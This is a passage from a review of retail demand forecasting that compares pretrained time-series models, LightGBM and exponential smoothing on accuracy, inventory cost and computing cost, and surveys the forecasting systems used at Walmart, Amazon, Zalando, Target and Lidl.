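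The published list of training data for Chronos-2 has 23 real datasets, on subjects such as electricity, taxi trips and weather, and does not include M5, Favorita or Rossmann (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026), in *Chronos-2*, an expanded version of the 2025 report). Leakage is unlikely to explain Iyer and Dabbeeru's main result, TimesFM's losses to LightGBM, because it would normally help a pretrained model.

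Yang and colleagues measured how much direct leakage helps by comparing rain gauges whose records were in Chronos's training files with nearby gauges whose records were not. The gauges from the training files were, if anything, harder to forecast. After adjusting for differences in difficulty, they put the largest plausible advantage from leakage at 5% to 6% of the model's training loss. They also deliberately added copies of series to the training data of several models. Most models needed 8 to 80 exposures to a copy before they forecast it measurably better, whereas Chronos's original training probably used each day of the rain records about once.

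The rainfall result may not apply to sales, and other tests have found larger effects. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment by Meyer's team in which adding related series to a small transformer's training data changed its error by about 12% on average. Even a 5% advantage would matter in retail, since the best M5 entries improved on exponential smoothing by less than that when forecasting individual products in individual stores.

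The safest test uses sales data that no developer could have trained on, such as a retailer's private records or sales made after the model's release. Hyndman recommends that companies test on their own data over several periods instead of relying on public leaderboards. Some newer benchmarks collect forecasts before the outcomes exist. This also rules out leakage, but the results take months to arrive.

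### Complex inside, simple to use

Chronos-2 is complex by Green and Armstrong's definition, because nobody can explain its forecasts by reading its 120 million weights. Montero-Manso and Hyndman instead measure complexity by the number of functions a method can choose from. Chronos-2 is as simple as possible by that measure, because a fixed model is a single function.

The limit on how much worse their error can be on new data is therefore very low. For 1,000 products with 100 effective observations each, it is 0.004, less than half the limit for a global method that chooses among a million functions. With a low limit, a test on past sales gives a reliable idea of how good the forecasts are, provided those sales were not in the training data, but the forecasts may still be poor.

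Ansari and colleagues list only two settings for the user to choose in zero-shot use: how much history to include and whether the model should share information between products. They recommend testing the model on past data with and without sharing. On a mid-range graphics processor, Chronos-2 takes 0.8 seconds per 100 series, so all 30,490 of M5's product-store series would take about four minutes. It also runs on an ordinary laptop, but more slowly. The forecasting library Darts now offers Chronos-2, TimesFM 2.5 and TiRex through a single interface, as Dai, Bader and Gysi (2026) describe in *Unified Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasting*.

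A pretrained model also needs no retraining when the product range changes, since every product is already new to it. Iyer and Dabbeeru left a fifth of the products out of LightGBM's training, then used it to forecast sales of those products. Because LightGBM relied on product labels that were missing from its training data, its forecasts came to only 66% to 93% of actual sales. Removing the labels largely fixed this but made it less accurate on the products it had trained on.

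Chronos-2 has limits that matter for ordering stock. It becomes less accurate with fewer than about ten past observations, so it does not solve the problem of forecasting product launches. It cannot use fixed information such as a product's brand or a store's size. It also gives separate quantiles for each day and does not simulate sales paths as De Rezende's white-box model does, so a retailer cannot directly work out how much stock a three-day delivery should contain.

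A planner can enter a different promotion schedule and see how the forecast changes. In one of Ansari and colleagues' examples, removing the promotions lowered the forecast to the level of ordinary sales. But if the model overestimates a promotion's effect, the planner has no coefficient to correct. Chen, Wang and colleagues at Amazon write in *Anchored FLoE* that a lack of trust keeps many companies on simple, interpretable models. Their system combines Chronos-2 with a network trained on the company's data, then applies a layer of business rules. The design may be sensible, but it brings back much of the work that pretrained models were supposed to remove.

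Hyndman concludes that pretrained models have changed how companies can produce forecasts but have not yet been shown to improve accuracy in general. For a retailer without forecasting specialists, the convenience may be reason enough to try one. A retailer that already runs a well-tuned LightGBM model has less to gain, except perhaps by averaging the two models' forecasts.

### Automated tools and language-model agents

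Automating the building of conventional models can also save expert labour. *AutoML* (automated machine learning) software prepares the data, tries several kinds of model and searches for good settings. *Structured Agentic Workflows for Financial Time-Series Modeling with LLMs and Reflective Feedback* (2025) notes that these systems usually treat forecasting as ordinary regression, so someone still has to construct inputs such as lagged sales by hand.

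Iyer and Dabbeeru's search for settings shows how little automatic tuning can add. Their procedure changed one LightGBM setting at a time and kept a change only if it clearly reduced the error on past test periods. After 557 runs, LightGBM's error on those periods was lower for all nine datasets. On a later period the search had not used, the new settings did worse than the starting ones on five datasets and better on only three. For soft drinks, the error rose from 0.435 to 0.507. One period per dataset is a noisy check, and the starting settings were already reasonable. Still, the result suggests that a retailer can skip much of the tuning, so LightGBM takes less work to set up than its many settings imply. The M5 team that finished 59th with very little work on its inputs is further evidence of this.

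Language-model agents could take over more of the job, including the choice of inputs. *TimeCopilot* (2025) describes software in which a language model examines a series, picks forecasting methods, tests them and explains its choice in plain language. *TimeSeriesScientist* (2025) divides similar work among four agents, which clean the data, choose models to try, fit and combine them, and write a report. On eight standard benchmarks, its errors were 10.4% lower on average than those of statistical methods.

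TimeSeriesScientist calls the resulting system white-box because its agents document every step. But a report on how an agent chose a neural network does not make the network's forecasts any easier to check or change. The term fits better when the agent chooses a readable model such as exponential smoothing.

There is little evidence that agents save retailers expert labour. *Empowering Time Series Forecasting with LLM-Agents* (2025) is a self-described preliminary study of an agent that improves forecasts by working on the data. *TemporalBench* (2026) notes that general-purpose agent systems lack dedicated time-series tests. Language models have improved a great deal since 2025, so the early results may understate what current agents can do.

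A convincing test would give an agent and an experienced analyst the same raw sales, stock records and promotion calendar from a retailer, then compare their forecasts and the staff hours each required. The test should use new sales data, because a language model's training data may have included M5's winning methods, or even its results. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that cleaning the test dataset cannot remove information already stored in a model's weights.

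## Inventory and computing costs

A lower forecast error saves a retailer money only if it improves decisions such as what to order. For slow-selling products it often makes little difference, because stores order in packs and the right order depends on unusually high demand as well as average demand. Published estimates of the computing cost of LightGBM and similar models are less than one cent a year per product-store series.

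### Pack sizes

Kolassa gives the example of a product that sells 3 units in a week. A forecast of 4 is clearly better than a forecast of 6. But if the store has no stock and can order only in packs of 8, it will order one pack either way. If it has 6 units left, neither forecast will lead to an order.

Kolassa knew of no published data on pack sizes, so he counted them for 929 products at a European retailer.

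| Units per pack | Products | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 168 | 18% |
| 2 to 5 | 19 | 2% |
| 6 | 159 | 17% |
| 8 to 10 | 109 | 12% |
| 12 | 381 | 41% |
| 15 to 100 | 93 | 10% |

Slow-selling products rarely need more than one such pack. In Kolassa's rerun of the M5 uncertainty competition, between 73% and 90% of the 97.5% quantiles were 6 units or fewer, depending on the method. Two methods with clearly different scores can therefore lead to nearly the same stock. However, the quantiles are for single days, and a store that receives two deliveries a week needs enough stock for several days.

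When a store orders in whole packs, forecast errors change its orders less often, but a persistent bias still affects average stock. Suppose a store orders a pack of 8 whenever its stock is below the forecast, and every stock level from 0 to 7 is equally likely. Forecasts of 4 and 6 lead to different orders only when the stock is 4 or 5, which is a quarter of the time. The orders then differ by a whole pack, so a forecast that is always 2 units higher still adds about 2 units to average stock.

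The M5 organisers cited three studies to support the claim that small gains in accuracy reduce inventory considerably. Kolassa objects that none of them applies to the daily restocking of shops. One used the monthly sales of an entire pharmaceutical company, another dealt with expensive aircraft parts, which do not come in multi-unit packs, and the third assumed values that are very unrealistic for retail. He makes an exception for promotions, when sales can be much larger than a pack. For example, with packs of 12 and an empty shelf, a forecast of 30 leads to an order for 3 packs and a forecast of 60 to an order for 5.

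### Simulated orders for Walmart's stores

Researchers measure a forecast's effect on costs by feeding it into a simulated store and adding up the cost of the store's orders, leftover stock and lost sales. *Forecast accuracy and inventory performance* (Theodorou, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2025) did this with M5's data and quantile forecasts from several popular methods. The simulated stores followed an *order-up-to* policy, ordering enough at each review to bring their stock, including deliveries on the way, up to a target. The researchers compared versions of this policy and different costs for holding stock, placing orders and losing sales.

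Forecast accuracy mattered more when the cost of holding a unit in stock was about the same as the cost of losing a sale, or higher. When lost sales cost more, as they do for most non-perishable groceries, the most accurate method was not always the best one, especially for products with intermittent sales and for short lead times and review periods. One likely reason is that expensive lost sales push the stock target towards the highest quantiles of forecast demand, which have little effect on an average accuracy score. Another is that a target covering only a day or two of slow sales is a small whole number, so different methods often produce the same target.

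In *Beyond Accuracy*, Marik, Saha and Chatterjee (2026) found a closer link between accuracy and cost, but they used an unusual ordering rule. They tested seven methods on one food department in Walmart's California stores over 28 days. Each day the simulated store ordered exactly that day's point forecast, with no safety stock and no lead time. Each leftover unit cost 1, and each missing unit cost 2, 5 or 10.

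The table leaves out a second gradient boosting model that performed almost the same as XGBoost. The LSTM and the temporal CNN are neural networks. The last column, calculated from the published costs, shows how far the average order exceeded average demand.

| Method | Root mean squared error | Daily cost, missing unit = 2 | Daily cost, missing unit = 5 | Demand met | Average excess order (units) |
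|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat yesterday's sales | 2.909 | 2.259 | 4.521 | 53% | 0.00 |
| Holt-Winters | 2.677 | 2.157 | 4.182 | 58% | 0.13 |
| ARIMA | 2.636 | 2.179 | 4.258 | 57% | 0.10 |
| XGBoost | 2.294 | 1.926 | 3.839 | 61% | 0.01 |
| LSTM | 2.207 | 1.858 | 3.704 | 62% | 0.01 |
| Temporal CNN | 2.260 | 1.888 | 3.674 | 63% | 0.10 |

The LSTM was the most accurate, but the temporal CNN led to lower inventory costs when a missing unit cost 5 or 10. ARIMA was also more accurate than Holt-Winters but led to higher inventory costs. In both pairs, the method with lower costs led to larger orders. When a missing unit costs five times as much as a leftover one, forecasting slightly too high lowers the total cost.

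At this cost ratio, the store should have ordered the 83% quantile of forecast demand instead of the point forecast. Suppose demand is Poisson with a mean of 2 units a day. A store that orders the correct mean of 2 pays an average of 3.25 a day. A store that orders 3 pays 2.31, or 29% less, even though 3 has a larger squared error as a forecast. The temporal CNN's cost was only 12% lower than Holt-Winters', so choosing the right quantile can save more than choosing a better forecasting method.

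Every method in the study met less than two thirds of demand, which no supermarket would accept. The machine learning models also had calendar and food-benefit data that the statistical methods lacked. Marik and colleagues describe a second simulation with a distribution centre supplying the stores, but report cost figures only for the simpler version.

Combining methods may also improve inventory performance. Petropoulos, Wang and Disney ran an earlier simulation in *The inventory performance of forecasting methods*, using M3's series and a fixed order-up-to policy. *Business Metric-Aware Forecasting for Inventory Management* (2023) reports that combinations of traditional methods had the best inventory performance in that simulation.

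### When less accurate forecasts give better service

The conflict between accuracy and service can be much sharper for spare parts. Chin, Cheng and Gunawan (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Service*, compared 38 methods on 3,828 parts with long runs of months without demand. Stock was reviewed monthly and deliveries took six months, so the target had to cover seven months:

stock target = 7 × forecast monthly demand + z × forecast spread × √7

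Every method used the same safety factor z. The simulation replayed 20,330 real orders and counted an order as filled only if every part in it was available.

| Method | Accuracy rank (of 38) | Orders filled completely | Stock (repeating last month's demand = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted moving average | 1 | 56% | 0.96 |
| Chronos-Bolt (small) | 3 | 57% | 0.54 |
| TimesFM | 8 | 54% | 0.37 |
| Repeat last month's demand | 11 | 63% | 1.00 |
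| TSB (a variant of Croston's method) | 15 | 79% | 1.22 |
| Croston's method | 35 | 86% | 1.42 |

Across all 38 methods, the correlation between the accuracy and service rankings was −0.555. The accuracy score was based on absolute error, which tends to be smaller for low forecasts when most months have no demand. Those low forecasts produced low stock targets. When Chin and colleagues multiplied all of TimesFM's forecasts for a sample of parts by 0.75, its error fell from 0.945 to 0.859, but the share of months in which stock covered all demand also fell, from 64% to 59%.

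Much of Croston's better service came from holding more stock, and a planner could also hold more stock with another method by raising z. When Chin and colleagues gave each method its own cost-minimising z, the correlation weakened to −0.28 and was no longer statistically significant. *Bridging Forecast Accuracy and Inventory KPIs* (2026) reports a similar conflict in simulated spare-parts data, where XGBoost and random forests were the most accurate but Croston-type methods could cost substantially less.

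Retail sales gave the opposite result. On monthly sales of 250 M5 products, the correlation was +0.36, so more accurate methods tended to give better service. Only about 5% of the months in the test year had no sales, but most of M5's daily product-store figures are zeros. The monthly result may therefore not apply to daily restocking.

The VN2 competition scored entrants on inventory cost instead of forecast accuracy. Entrants placed six weekly orders for 599 product-store pairs at a grocery retailer, and each order became available for sale after two full weeks. Each lost sale cost 1, and each unit left at the end of a week cost 0.2. *One Global Model, Many Behaviors* (Szabłowski, 2026) describes the winning entry, which forecast demand with the gradient boosting software CatBoost. It treated weeks when a product was out of stock, about 11% of the history, as missing data instead of zero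 demand. A separate rule then estimated how much stock would be left when the order arrived and set a stock target that balanced the two costs. The win shows that gradient boosting can do well on cost, but not how much of the result came from the forecasts and how much from the ordering rule.

### Smaller sets of statistical models

Retailers can save computing time by letting automatic exponential smoothing choose from fewer models. Petropoulos and colleagues tested this on 50,045 monthly series from the M1, M3 and M4 forecasting competitions. They left out models with multiplicative trends, which grow by a constant percentage, and models whose trend never levels off. They also left out models that combine percentage errors with fixed seasonal amounts.

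| Method | Error (MASE) | Seconds per series |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing, all 19 models | 1.046 | 1.268 |
| Exponential smoothing, 15 models without multiplicative trends | 0.947 | 0.797 |
| Exponential smoothing, reduced set of 8 | 0.942 | 0.365 |
| ARIMA, up to 4 terms | 0.931 | 4.281 |
| ARIMA, up to 8 terms | 0.941 | 255.347 |
| LightGBM, one global model | 0.921 | 7.724 |

The reduced set had 10% less error than the full set and took 71% less computing time. Nearly all of the accuracy gain came from removing multiplicative trends. A product that grows by 5% a month for 18 months reaches 2.4 times its starting level, so projecting a short burst of growth forward can produce an absurd forecast. The standard R software has excluded models with these trends by default since 2015. For users of that default, the reduced set improves accuracy by only 0.5% but still cuts computing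 time by more than half.

LightGBM had 2.2% less error than the reduced set and took 21 times as long. That time included a search through 240 combinations of settings, which a retailer would not need to repeat for every forecast.

Petropoulos and colleagues then compared full and reduced sets of exponential smoothing models with a simplified LightGBM version of M5's winning method. They tested the methods on 28,298 of Walmart's product-store series over 13 consecutive 28-day periods, instead of the single period in M5. The average RMSSE was 0.717 for LightGBM, 0.713 for the full set and 0.714 for the reduced set. The reduced set took 0.416 seconds per series and LightGBM took 0.710.

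In M5 itself, the winner had beaten exponential smoothing by about 3% at this level. Petropoulos and colleagues suggest that their result differed because they weighted all series equally instead of by revenue and tested a whole year. Their copy was also weaker than the original. It left out the recursive models, which were half of the winner's 220, and their list of inputs does not include prices. The test is good evidence that the two approaches are about equally accurate for a typical product in a Walmart store. It does not cover totals, where the M5 winner had its largest advantage, or retailers with frequent promotions.

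For 1 billion product-store series, Petropoulos and colleagues estimate that one run of LightGBM would cost $9,850 and one run of the reduced set $5,800. The difference would be about $211,000 a year with weekly forecasts and $1.5 million with daily ones. Even with daily forecasts, that is 0.15 cents per series a year.

### Combining and retraining global models

In *The cost of ensembling*, Marco Zanotti measured what retailers gain by averaging several global models. He forecast M5's product-store series for a year and retrained the models every week. The table shows some of the results. RMSSE here compares errors with week-to-week changes in sales, so the scores cannot be compared with those from M5.

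| Method | RMSSE | Quantile loss | Computing hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled linear regression | 0.760 | 0.269 | 3.2 |
| XGBoost | 0.739 | 0.246 | 4.3 |
| LightGBM | 0.755 | 0.247 | 12.3 |
| Average of the 2 most accurate models | 0.741 | 0.244 | 16.6 |
| Average of the 4 most accurate models | 0.743 | 0.241 | 25.7 |

Zanotti concludes that combining models consistently improves accuracy, but on M5 no combination beat XGBoost's point forecasts. Averaging four models reduced the quantile loss by 2% and took six times as long. On the online sales data from the VN1 competition, averaging the two best models reduced the point forecast error by 5% relative to the better one, and all the computing took less than 40 minutes.

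These results also help separate the benefit of using trees from the benefit of training on many series. On M5, XGBoost's error was only 2.8% lower than the pooled regression's, and LightGBM's was only 0.7% lower. On VN1, however, the regression's error was more than three times XGBoost's, so a linear model is not always a safe substitute.

Retraining less often saved more than choosing a cheaper combination. On M5, retraining every two weeks instead of every week cut computing time by about a third. When Zanotti did not retrain the models during the year, the error of the combined forecasts rose by less than 2% for point forecasts and somewhat more for quantile forecasts. For a retailer with 1 billion series, the average cost of a combination fell from about $2.25 million to $500,000.

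Wellens, Udenio and Boute, in *Transfer learning for hierarchical forecasting*, reduced the computing cost of each retraining. The winning entry in the M5 competition contained about 660,000 decision trees, many of which had learned similar patterns for different stores. Wellens and colleagues worked with the winner's ten recursive store models. They trained one model for each of the three states and copied it to the stores in that state. For each store, they kept every split in the trees and recalculated only the predictions at the ends of the branches, using a year of that store's sales.

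This cut training time by about 25% with similar overall accuracy. Forecasts for totals improved slightly, but those for individual products became up to 1% worse. Copying the state models without adjusting them cut training time by about 70% but increased the error by 5%.

The three studies' cost estimates vary widely, even after converting them to the cost per series.

| Estimate | Models | Retraining | Annual cost | Cost per series |
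|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petropoulos and colleagues | Simplified M5 winner | Weekly | $512,000 for 1 billion series | 0.05 cents |
| *The cost of ensembling* | Average of eight combinations | Weekly | $2.25 million for 1 billion series | 0.23 cents |
| Wellens and colleagues | Six LightGBM models per series | Every two weeks | $686,000 for 100 million series | 0.69 cents |

The researchers used different computers, prices and versions of the models, so a retailer should time its own system before relying on any of these figures. The estimates also leave out most of the experiments needed to choose inputs and settings, which can require training the models many times.

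### Forecasts that keep changing

Forecasts can also cost money by changing too often. Suppose a retailer forecasts sales of 500 cases of shampoo for the third week of June, raises the forecast to 650 a week later, and lowers it to 480 the week after that. The buyer may have to change an order twice, and the supplier may have to reschedule production. These changes hardly affect a store that receives its order the next morning, because only the latest forecast matters.

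In simple exponential smoothing, each forecast revision is the latest error multiplied by the smoothing weight α, so its size is easy to predict. Retraining a LightGBM model can change its forecasts less predictably, because it changes the trees.

In *Accuracy-Preserving Stability Regularization for Large-Scale Retail Demand Forecasting*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied a related kind of stability on up to 4,000 M5 series. They measured how much a forecast moves from one day to the next, rather than how much the forecast for the same day changes between updates. They combined XGBoost with a small neural network that summarises recent sales, and added a penalty to the training loss for day-to-day changes in the forecast.

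The forecasts moved 6.7% to 7.7% less than XGBoost's, while the root mean squared error rose by at most 0.7%. The whole procedure took 4 to 10 times as long. Most of the extra time came from the neural network, which did not make the forecasts more accurate. Applying exponential smoothing to XGBoost's finished forecasts was much simpler and nearly halved their movement, but raised the error by about 2%.

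Smoother forecasts are not always more useful. If a store sells twice as much on Saturdays, its forecast should jump that day. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test revisions between updates or simulate inventory, so their results do not show that smoother forecasts save money.

### A break-even calculation

Whether machine learning pays for itself depends on the retailer's size and current forecasting method. The following calculation is for a hypothetical retailer that uses exponential smoothing and is considering LightGBM. The computing cost is the highest of the three published estimates, and all other figures are assumptions.

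| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Product-store series | 2 million (200 stores with 10,000 products each) |
| Safety stock per series | 5 units that cost $3 each |
| Annual cost of holding stock | 20% of its value |
| Profit lost when demand exceeds stock | $1 per series per year |
| Extra staff | 2 people at $150,000 a year each |
| Computing | 0.69 cents per series per year |

Safety stock costs 5 × $3 × 20% = $3 per series per year. Adding $1 for lost sales gives $4 per series, or $8 million for the chain. If stores keep their safety stock at a fixed multiple of the typical forecast error, both costs fall in proportion to that error. The new system costs $300,000 for staff and about $14,000 for computing, so it breaks even if it reduces the error by $314,000 ÷ $8 million, or 3.9%.

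The table applies this calculation to several situations. The 3.4% is the M5 winner's advantage at product-store level. The promotion figures come from Ma and Fildes's test, where error was about 15% lower than with exponential smoothing and about 2% lower than with a regression that used promotion data.

| Situation | Annual saving | Annual cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few promotions, 3.4% less error | $272,000 | $314,000 | −$42,000 |
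| The same, but pack sizes absorb half the saving | $136,000 | $314,000 | −$178,000 |
| Few promotions, five times as many series | $1,360,000 | $369,000 | +$991,000 |
| Frequent promotions, LightGBM replaces exponential smoothing | $1,200,000 | $314,000 | +$886,000 |
| Frequent promotions, LightGBM replaces a regression with promotion data | $160,000 | $314,000 | −$154,000 |

The last row probably overstates the extra cost, because a retailer that maintains such a regression already employs some of the necessary staff. Computing makes up 4% of the cost in the first row. Even if computing cost ten times as much, the break-even point would rise only from 3.9% to 5.5%.

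The calculation leaves out fresh food that spoils and any savings from better forecasts of totals, such as those from more accurate staff schedules. An extra $42,000 a year from these sources would let the retailer in the first row break even.

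## Systems in use at large retailers

Walmart, Amazon, Zalando and Lidl all report using machine learning to forecast demand. Their accounts are good evidence that these models can run daily or weekly on hundreds of millions of time series. The accounts are much weaker evidence about accuracy, because none compares the models with a well-tuned statistical method given the same information. Smaller chains have been slower to adopt machine learning, mostly because they lack staff and suitable software.

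### Walmart's move from exponential smoothing

In early 2019 Walmart was replacing the exponential smoothing system it used for its American stores. BigDATAwire's *How Walmart Uses Nvidia GPUs for Better Demand Forecasting* (2019) reports a talk about the change by John Bowman, a data science director at Walmart Labs. The old system, made by JDA Software, forecast each product's weekly sales for the whole country and then divided the totals among the stores. It covered about 500 million product-store series, roughly 16,000 times as many as in the M5 competition, and looked 52 weeks ahead. When Walmart invited bids for a new system a few years earlier, the old one beat three of the four outside vendors.

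Walmart's own replacement used a weighted average of two models, which was clearly better than either alone. One was gradient boosting with about 350 inputs, including recent sales, promotions and food-benefit data. The other was a state space model built on the Kalman filter, which one successful M5 entry also used. Bowman said Walmart relied mainly on the state space model because it was fast and the company needed accuracy at long horizons. Walmart had about 12 hours each weekend to produce all its forecasts, or more than 11,000 series a second. In March 2019 the new system handled about 20% of the forecasting, and Walmart planned to move the rest to it by the end of the year.

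The size of the gain is unclear. BigDATAwire describes it as a 1.7% increase in accuracy over the old system. But Bowman said Walmart would lose 1.7 percentage points if it couldn't run XGBoost and other methods that need graphics processors, which would make the figure a comparison with a simpler version of the new system. NVIDIA, which makes the processors, puts the improvement at 4% in its brochure *AI Accelerated Retail Forecasting*. The two figures could describe the same change, since an error that falls from 40% to 38.3% falls by 1.7 points, or about 4%, but neither source gives the actual error. BigDATAwire also suggests a benefit of billions of dollars, but Bowman's figure measures forecast accuracy, not sales or profit.

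Seaman and Bowman, two Walmart forecasters, later welcomed M5, writing in *Applicability of the M5 to Forecasting at Walmart* (2022) that the competition came close to the difficulties of forecasting in industry. But M5 had a single scoring rule, and Seaman had argued in *Considerations of a retail forecasting practitioner* (2018) that pricing and inventory need different objectives and error measures even when both use forecasts of the same product's sales. Walmart's choice of software also varied with the task. In 2019 its online business used a standard statistical package for daily forecasts of total sales (Chobanyan and Fatnani, *Enabling SAS® Forecast Server To Perform Best On Automated walmart.com Sales Forecasting*, 2019).

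### Amazon and Target

Amazon moved from textbook methods to neural networks over more than a decade. According to Amazon Science's *The history of Amazon’s forecasting algorithm*, the company's 2008 system used standard time series methods, with separate components for seasonal products, price changes and uncertainty. These components were hard to maintain, so Amazon built a random forest that learned from products in all categories and forecast quantiles.

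Amazon tried neural networks in the summers of 2014 and 2015, but they did not beat the forest. A later network, trained directly on quantile loss at several horizons, did. It used the same hand-built inputs as the forest, so this comparison comes closer than most to testing the model alone. But the training objective had also changed, and the earlier failures suggest that this mattered a great deal. Amazon later added networks that construct their own inputs, and in December 2020 it published a transformer version. By August 2020 its system was forecasting demand for more than 400 million products a day, according to an announcement for a forecasting service that AWS sells (AWS, 2020).

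Amazon Science credits the network with a "15-fold improvement in forecast accuracy" but names no error measure. The figure is hard to believe if it refers to ordinary forecast error. If a product sells an average of 100 units a week and purchases arrive at random, even a perfect forecast is typically off by about 10 units. A 15-fold improvement would mean the previous system was off by at least 150, which is worse than forecasting zero every week. Fildes and colleagues cite a much more plausible claim from a 2017 Amazon talk, a 15% improvement over a basic state space model. The two figures may refer to different comparisons.

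Target, another American chain, built a system of similar scale with statistical models. *Forecasting at Scale* (Yelland, Baz and colleagues) describes nearly one billion forecasts a week, from 1 to 52 weeks ahead, at every level down to a single product in one store. The system groups products into clusters before it estimates the models, which use about four years of sales and more than 30 inputs. Target also required that users could see which factors had influenced a forecast and by how much. A retailer can therefore produce explainable forecasts at this scale, although the introduction to these articles gives no figures to show how much accuracy, if any, was lost by making them explainable. *Developing a Modern Retail Forecasting System* (Yelland and Baz, 2020) attributes much of the difficulty of building the system to combining statistics, software engineering and business practice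 in one project.

### Different models for different jobs at Zalando

Zalando, the online fashion retailer, has published the most detail. It orders much of its stock before the season and cannot reorder it, so its pricing department uses forecasts mainly to set discounts. The department has used transformers since 2019. *Deep Learning based Forecasting* (Kunz, Birr and colleagues, 2023) describes a model with about 53 million parameters that forecasts demand for up to a million articles in 14 countries, 26 weeks ahead, at 15 discount levels. Zalando built the model so that a larger discount can never lower the forecast. Without this constraint, the model might learn from past data that larger discounts reduce demand, for example because shops discount the articles that are selling badly.

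They compared the model with three others on clothing sales in Germany over ten weeks in 2022, with each forecast covering the coming week. The error in the table is based on squared errors weighted by price, and forecasting zero for everything would score 1. Bias is how far total forecasts exceeded total demand, also weighted by price.

| Method | Error | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat last week's demand | 0.603 | +8% |
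| DeepAR (neural network) | 0.593 | +9% |
| LightGBM | 0.489 | +30% |
| Zalando's transformer | 0.449 | −5% |

The transformer's error was 8% lower than LightGBM's, but the gap was less than 2% on unweighted squared error. LightGBM's forecasts were also 30% too high overall, which looks more like a fault in its setup than a limit of decision trees, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap. Kunz and colleagues did not test exponential smoothing. Repeating last week's demand worked well for best-selling articles in ordinary weeks but was nearly useless around the start and end of sales events.

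Zalando chose LightGBM instead for restocking. Presbitero, Syren and colleagues (2025) built a service that recommends orders to merchants who sell through Zalando's logistics business, described in *Building a dynamic inventory optimisation system*. They tried deep learning, including the Temporal Fusion Transformer, but preferred LightGBM because it was fast and needed little infrastructure. Their weekly run covers 5 million products, counting each size and colour separately, and takes less than two hours. Training Zalando's pricing transformer took about 45 hours and cost $275. Presbitero and colleagues do not report how accurate the rejected models were.

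By 2026 the pricing department was producing about 10 billion forecasts a day across all articles, markets, future dates and price levels. In the PyCon DE talk *How to compare apples with oranges*, two of its scientists said they used both boosted trees and transformers, and that combining them had not helped much so far. They also showed that in some weeks of November and December their forecast barely beat repeating the previous day's sales, a weak baseline because it ignores the day of the week.

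The discount supermarket chain Lidl uses LightGBM to make hundreds of millions of forecasts a day, according to the abstract of the PyCon DE & PyData talk *Mastering Demand Forecasting* (2025). Unlike the M5 winner, Lidl trains a separate model for each product in each warehouse, although it adds information from higher levels for promotions and holidays. These local models may be workable because warehouse series are smoother than store series. The abstract reports no comparison with a global model or with exponential smoothing.

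### Why the reported gains do not isolate the model

A retailer that installs a new forecasting system usually changes several things at once. Walmart changed its models, inputs, hardware and method of producing store forecasts. Amazon's forecasting team grew from ten people, none of them scientists, to nearly 200. Some of the improvement might therefore have come from cleaner data or closer attention rather than from the new models.

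Presbitero, Syrén and colleagues (2026), in *Paper Announcement*, simulated a year of orders under Zalando's restocking service for about 2 million articles and 800 merchants. The service combines quantile forecasts with a new ordering rule, and they estimated that following every recommendation would raise the value of goods sold by 22% over the merchants' own decisions. The gain fell to 6% with point forecasts in place of quantile forecasts, and to between 5% and 13% with quantile forecasts but standard ordering rules. The 22% gain therefore depended on both the quantile forecasts and the new ordering rule. All these versions used Zalando's own forecasts, so the test cannot show whether LightGBM was better than a statistical method that also produces quantiles.

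| Retailer and period | Comparison | Reported gain | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart, 2019 | Old system, or new system without its slower methods | 1.7 points of accuracy | Inputs, hardware, averaging of models |
| Amazon, after 2015 | Neural network and earlier production system | "15-fold" accuracy | Training objective |
| Zalando pricing, 2022 | Test on ten past weeks | 8% less error than LightGBM | Possibly the care taken in tuning |
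| Zalando restocking, 2023–24 | Simulation against merchants' orders | 22% more sales by value | Ordering rule, full adoption assumed |
| Target, about 2020 | None given | None given | – |
| Lidl, 2025 | None given | None given | – |

The retailers' own staff reported all the gains in the table, most of them in conference talks, company blogs or recruitment material. A chain that tried LightGBM and went back to exponential smoothing has little reason to announce it, and the failures that do become public tend to be ones the company has already fixed. Walmart's first version of its new system ran on the data-processing software Spark, which crashed so often that the team spent more than six weeks on it without being able to produce new forecasts. The old exponential smoothing system supplied the stores' forecasts in the meantime. At Zalando, a model trained mainly on best-selling articles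 had a lower error than one trained on all articles, but once it was partly in use, the team found that its total forecast was too high.

Comparing forecast error before and after a new model is installed can mislead when the product range changes. Zalando's scientists simulated 10,000 products and gave each one a nearly perfect forecast. The overall relative error ranged from about 0.2 to 0.6 depending on the share of fast sellers, although the quality of the forecasts never changed. A retailer that dropped many slow sellers in the year it installed a new model would see its error fall even if the model were no better.

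Running both models at the same time and randomly assigning products or markets to them would avoid most of these problems, as long as the ordering or pricing rule stayed the same. Zalando runs randomised trials before it adopts a new forecast. Its scientists said successful changes were typically worth millions of euros, but they did not publish the trials, and they said it was very hard to put a value on a given gain in accuracy.

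### Retailers that kept simple methods

The companies that publish accounts of their systems are not typical. When Fildes and colleagues reviewed retail practice in 2018, the latest survey devoted to it was from 1993. In that survey, judgement was the most common forecasting method, followed by simple methods based on past sales. A broader survey in 2006 had much the same results.

Fildes and colleagues therefore consulted eight companies themselves. They name exponential smoothing with adjustments for promotions and events as the most common method, although their summaries of five chains list mostly software based on regression. The companies were largely satisfied with their models. Eight is too few to estimate how common each method is, and the retailers were not a random sample, but the reasons they gave help to explain why change is slow:

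- **Skills.** One health and beauty chain had 14 people for store forecasting and restocking, with 55 million product-location combinations. Few retailers employed trained statisticians or forecasters.
- **Software.** The big suppliers sold more advanced models as extra modules or had to adapt them to each customer's data, and many retailers were tied to older systems.
- **Computing time.** Some chains had to forecast more than 40,000 products in hundreds of stores overnight.

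A software supplier's choice of forecasting method can affect many retailers at once. *High-frequency forecasting for grocery point-of-sales* (Dharmawardane, Sillanpää and Holmström, 2021) describes work with a Nordic supplier that had customers on every continent. The supplier forecast weekly sales with the Holt-Winters method, then divided them among the days using rules set by hand. The researchers replaced both steps with TBATS, a statistical method related to exponential smoothing that can follow weekly and yearly cycles together. The change removed manual work and made forecasts for perishable food more accurate, while forecasts for very slow sellers were about as good as before.

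By September 2021 the evidence had persuaded the same reviewers, Fildes, Kolassa and Ma, that global machine learning models were generally more accurate when a retailer has many related series. But in *Post-script* they doubted that many companies had the skills and computing power to use these models well, and thought the gain might not always justify the investment. Free software has since made some of the work easier. For example, Zalando's restocking team uses an open-source library from Nixtla to build the lagged inputs for LightGBM.

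### Empty shelves

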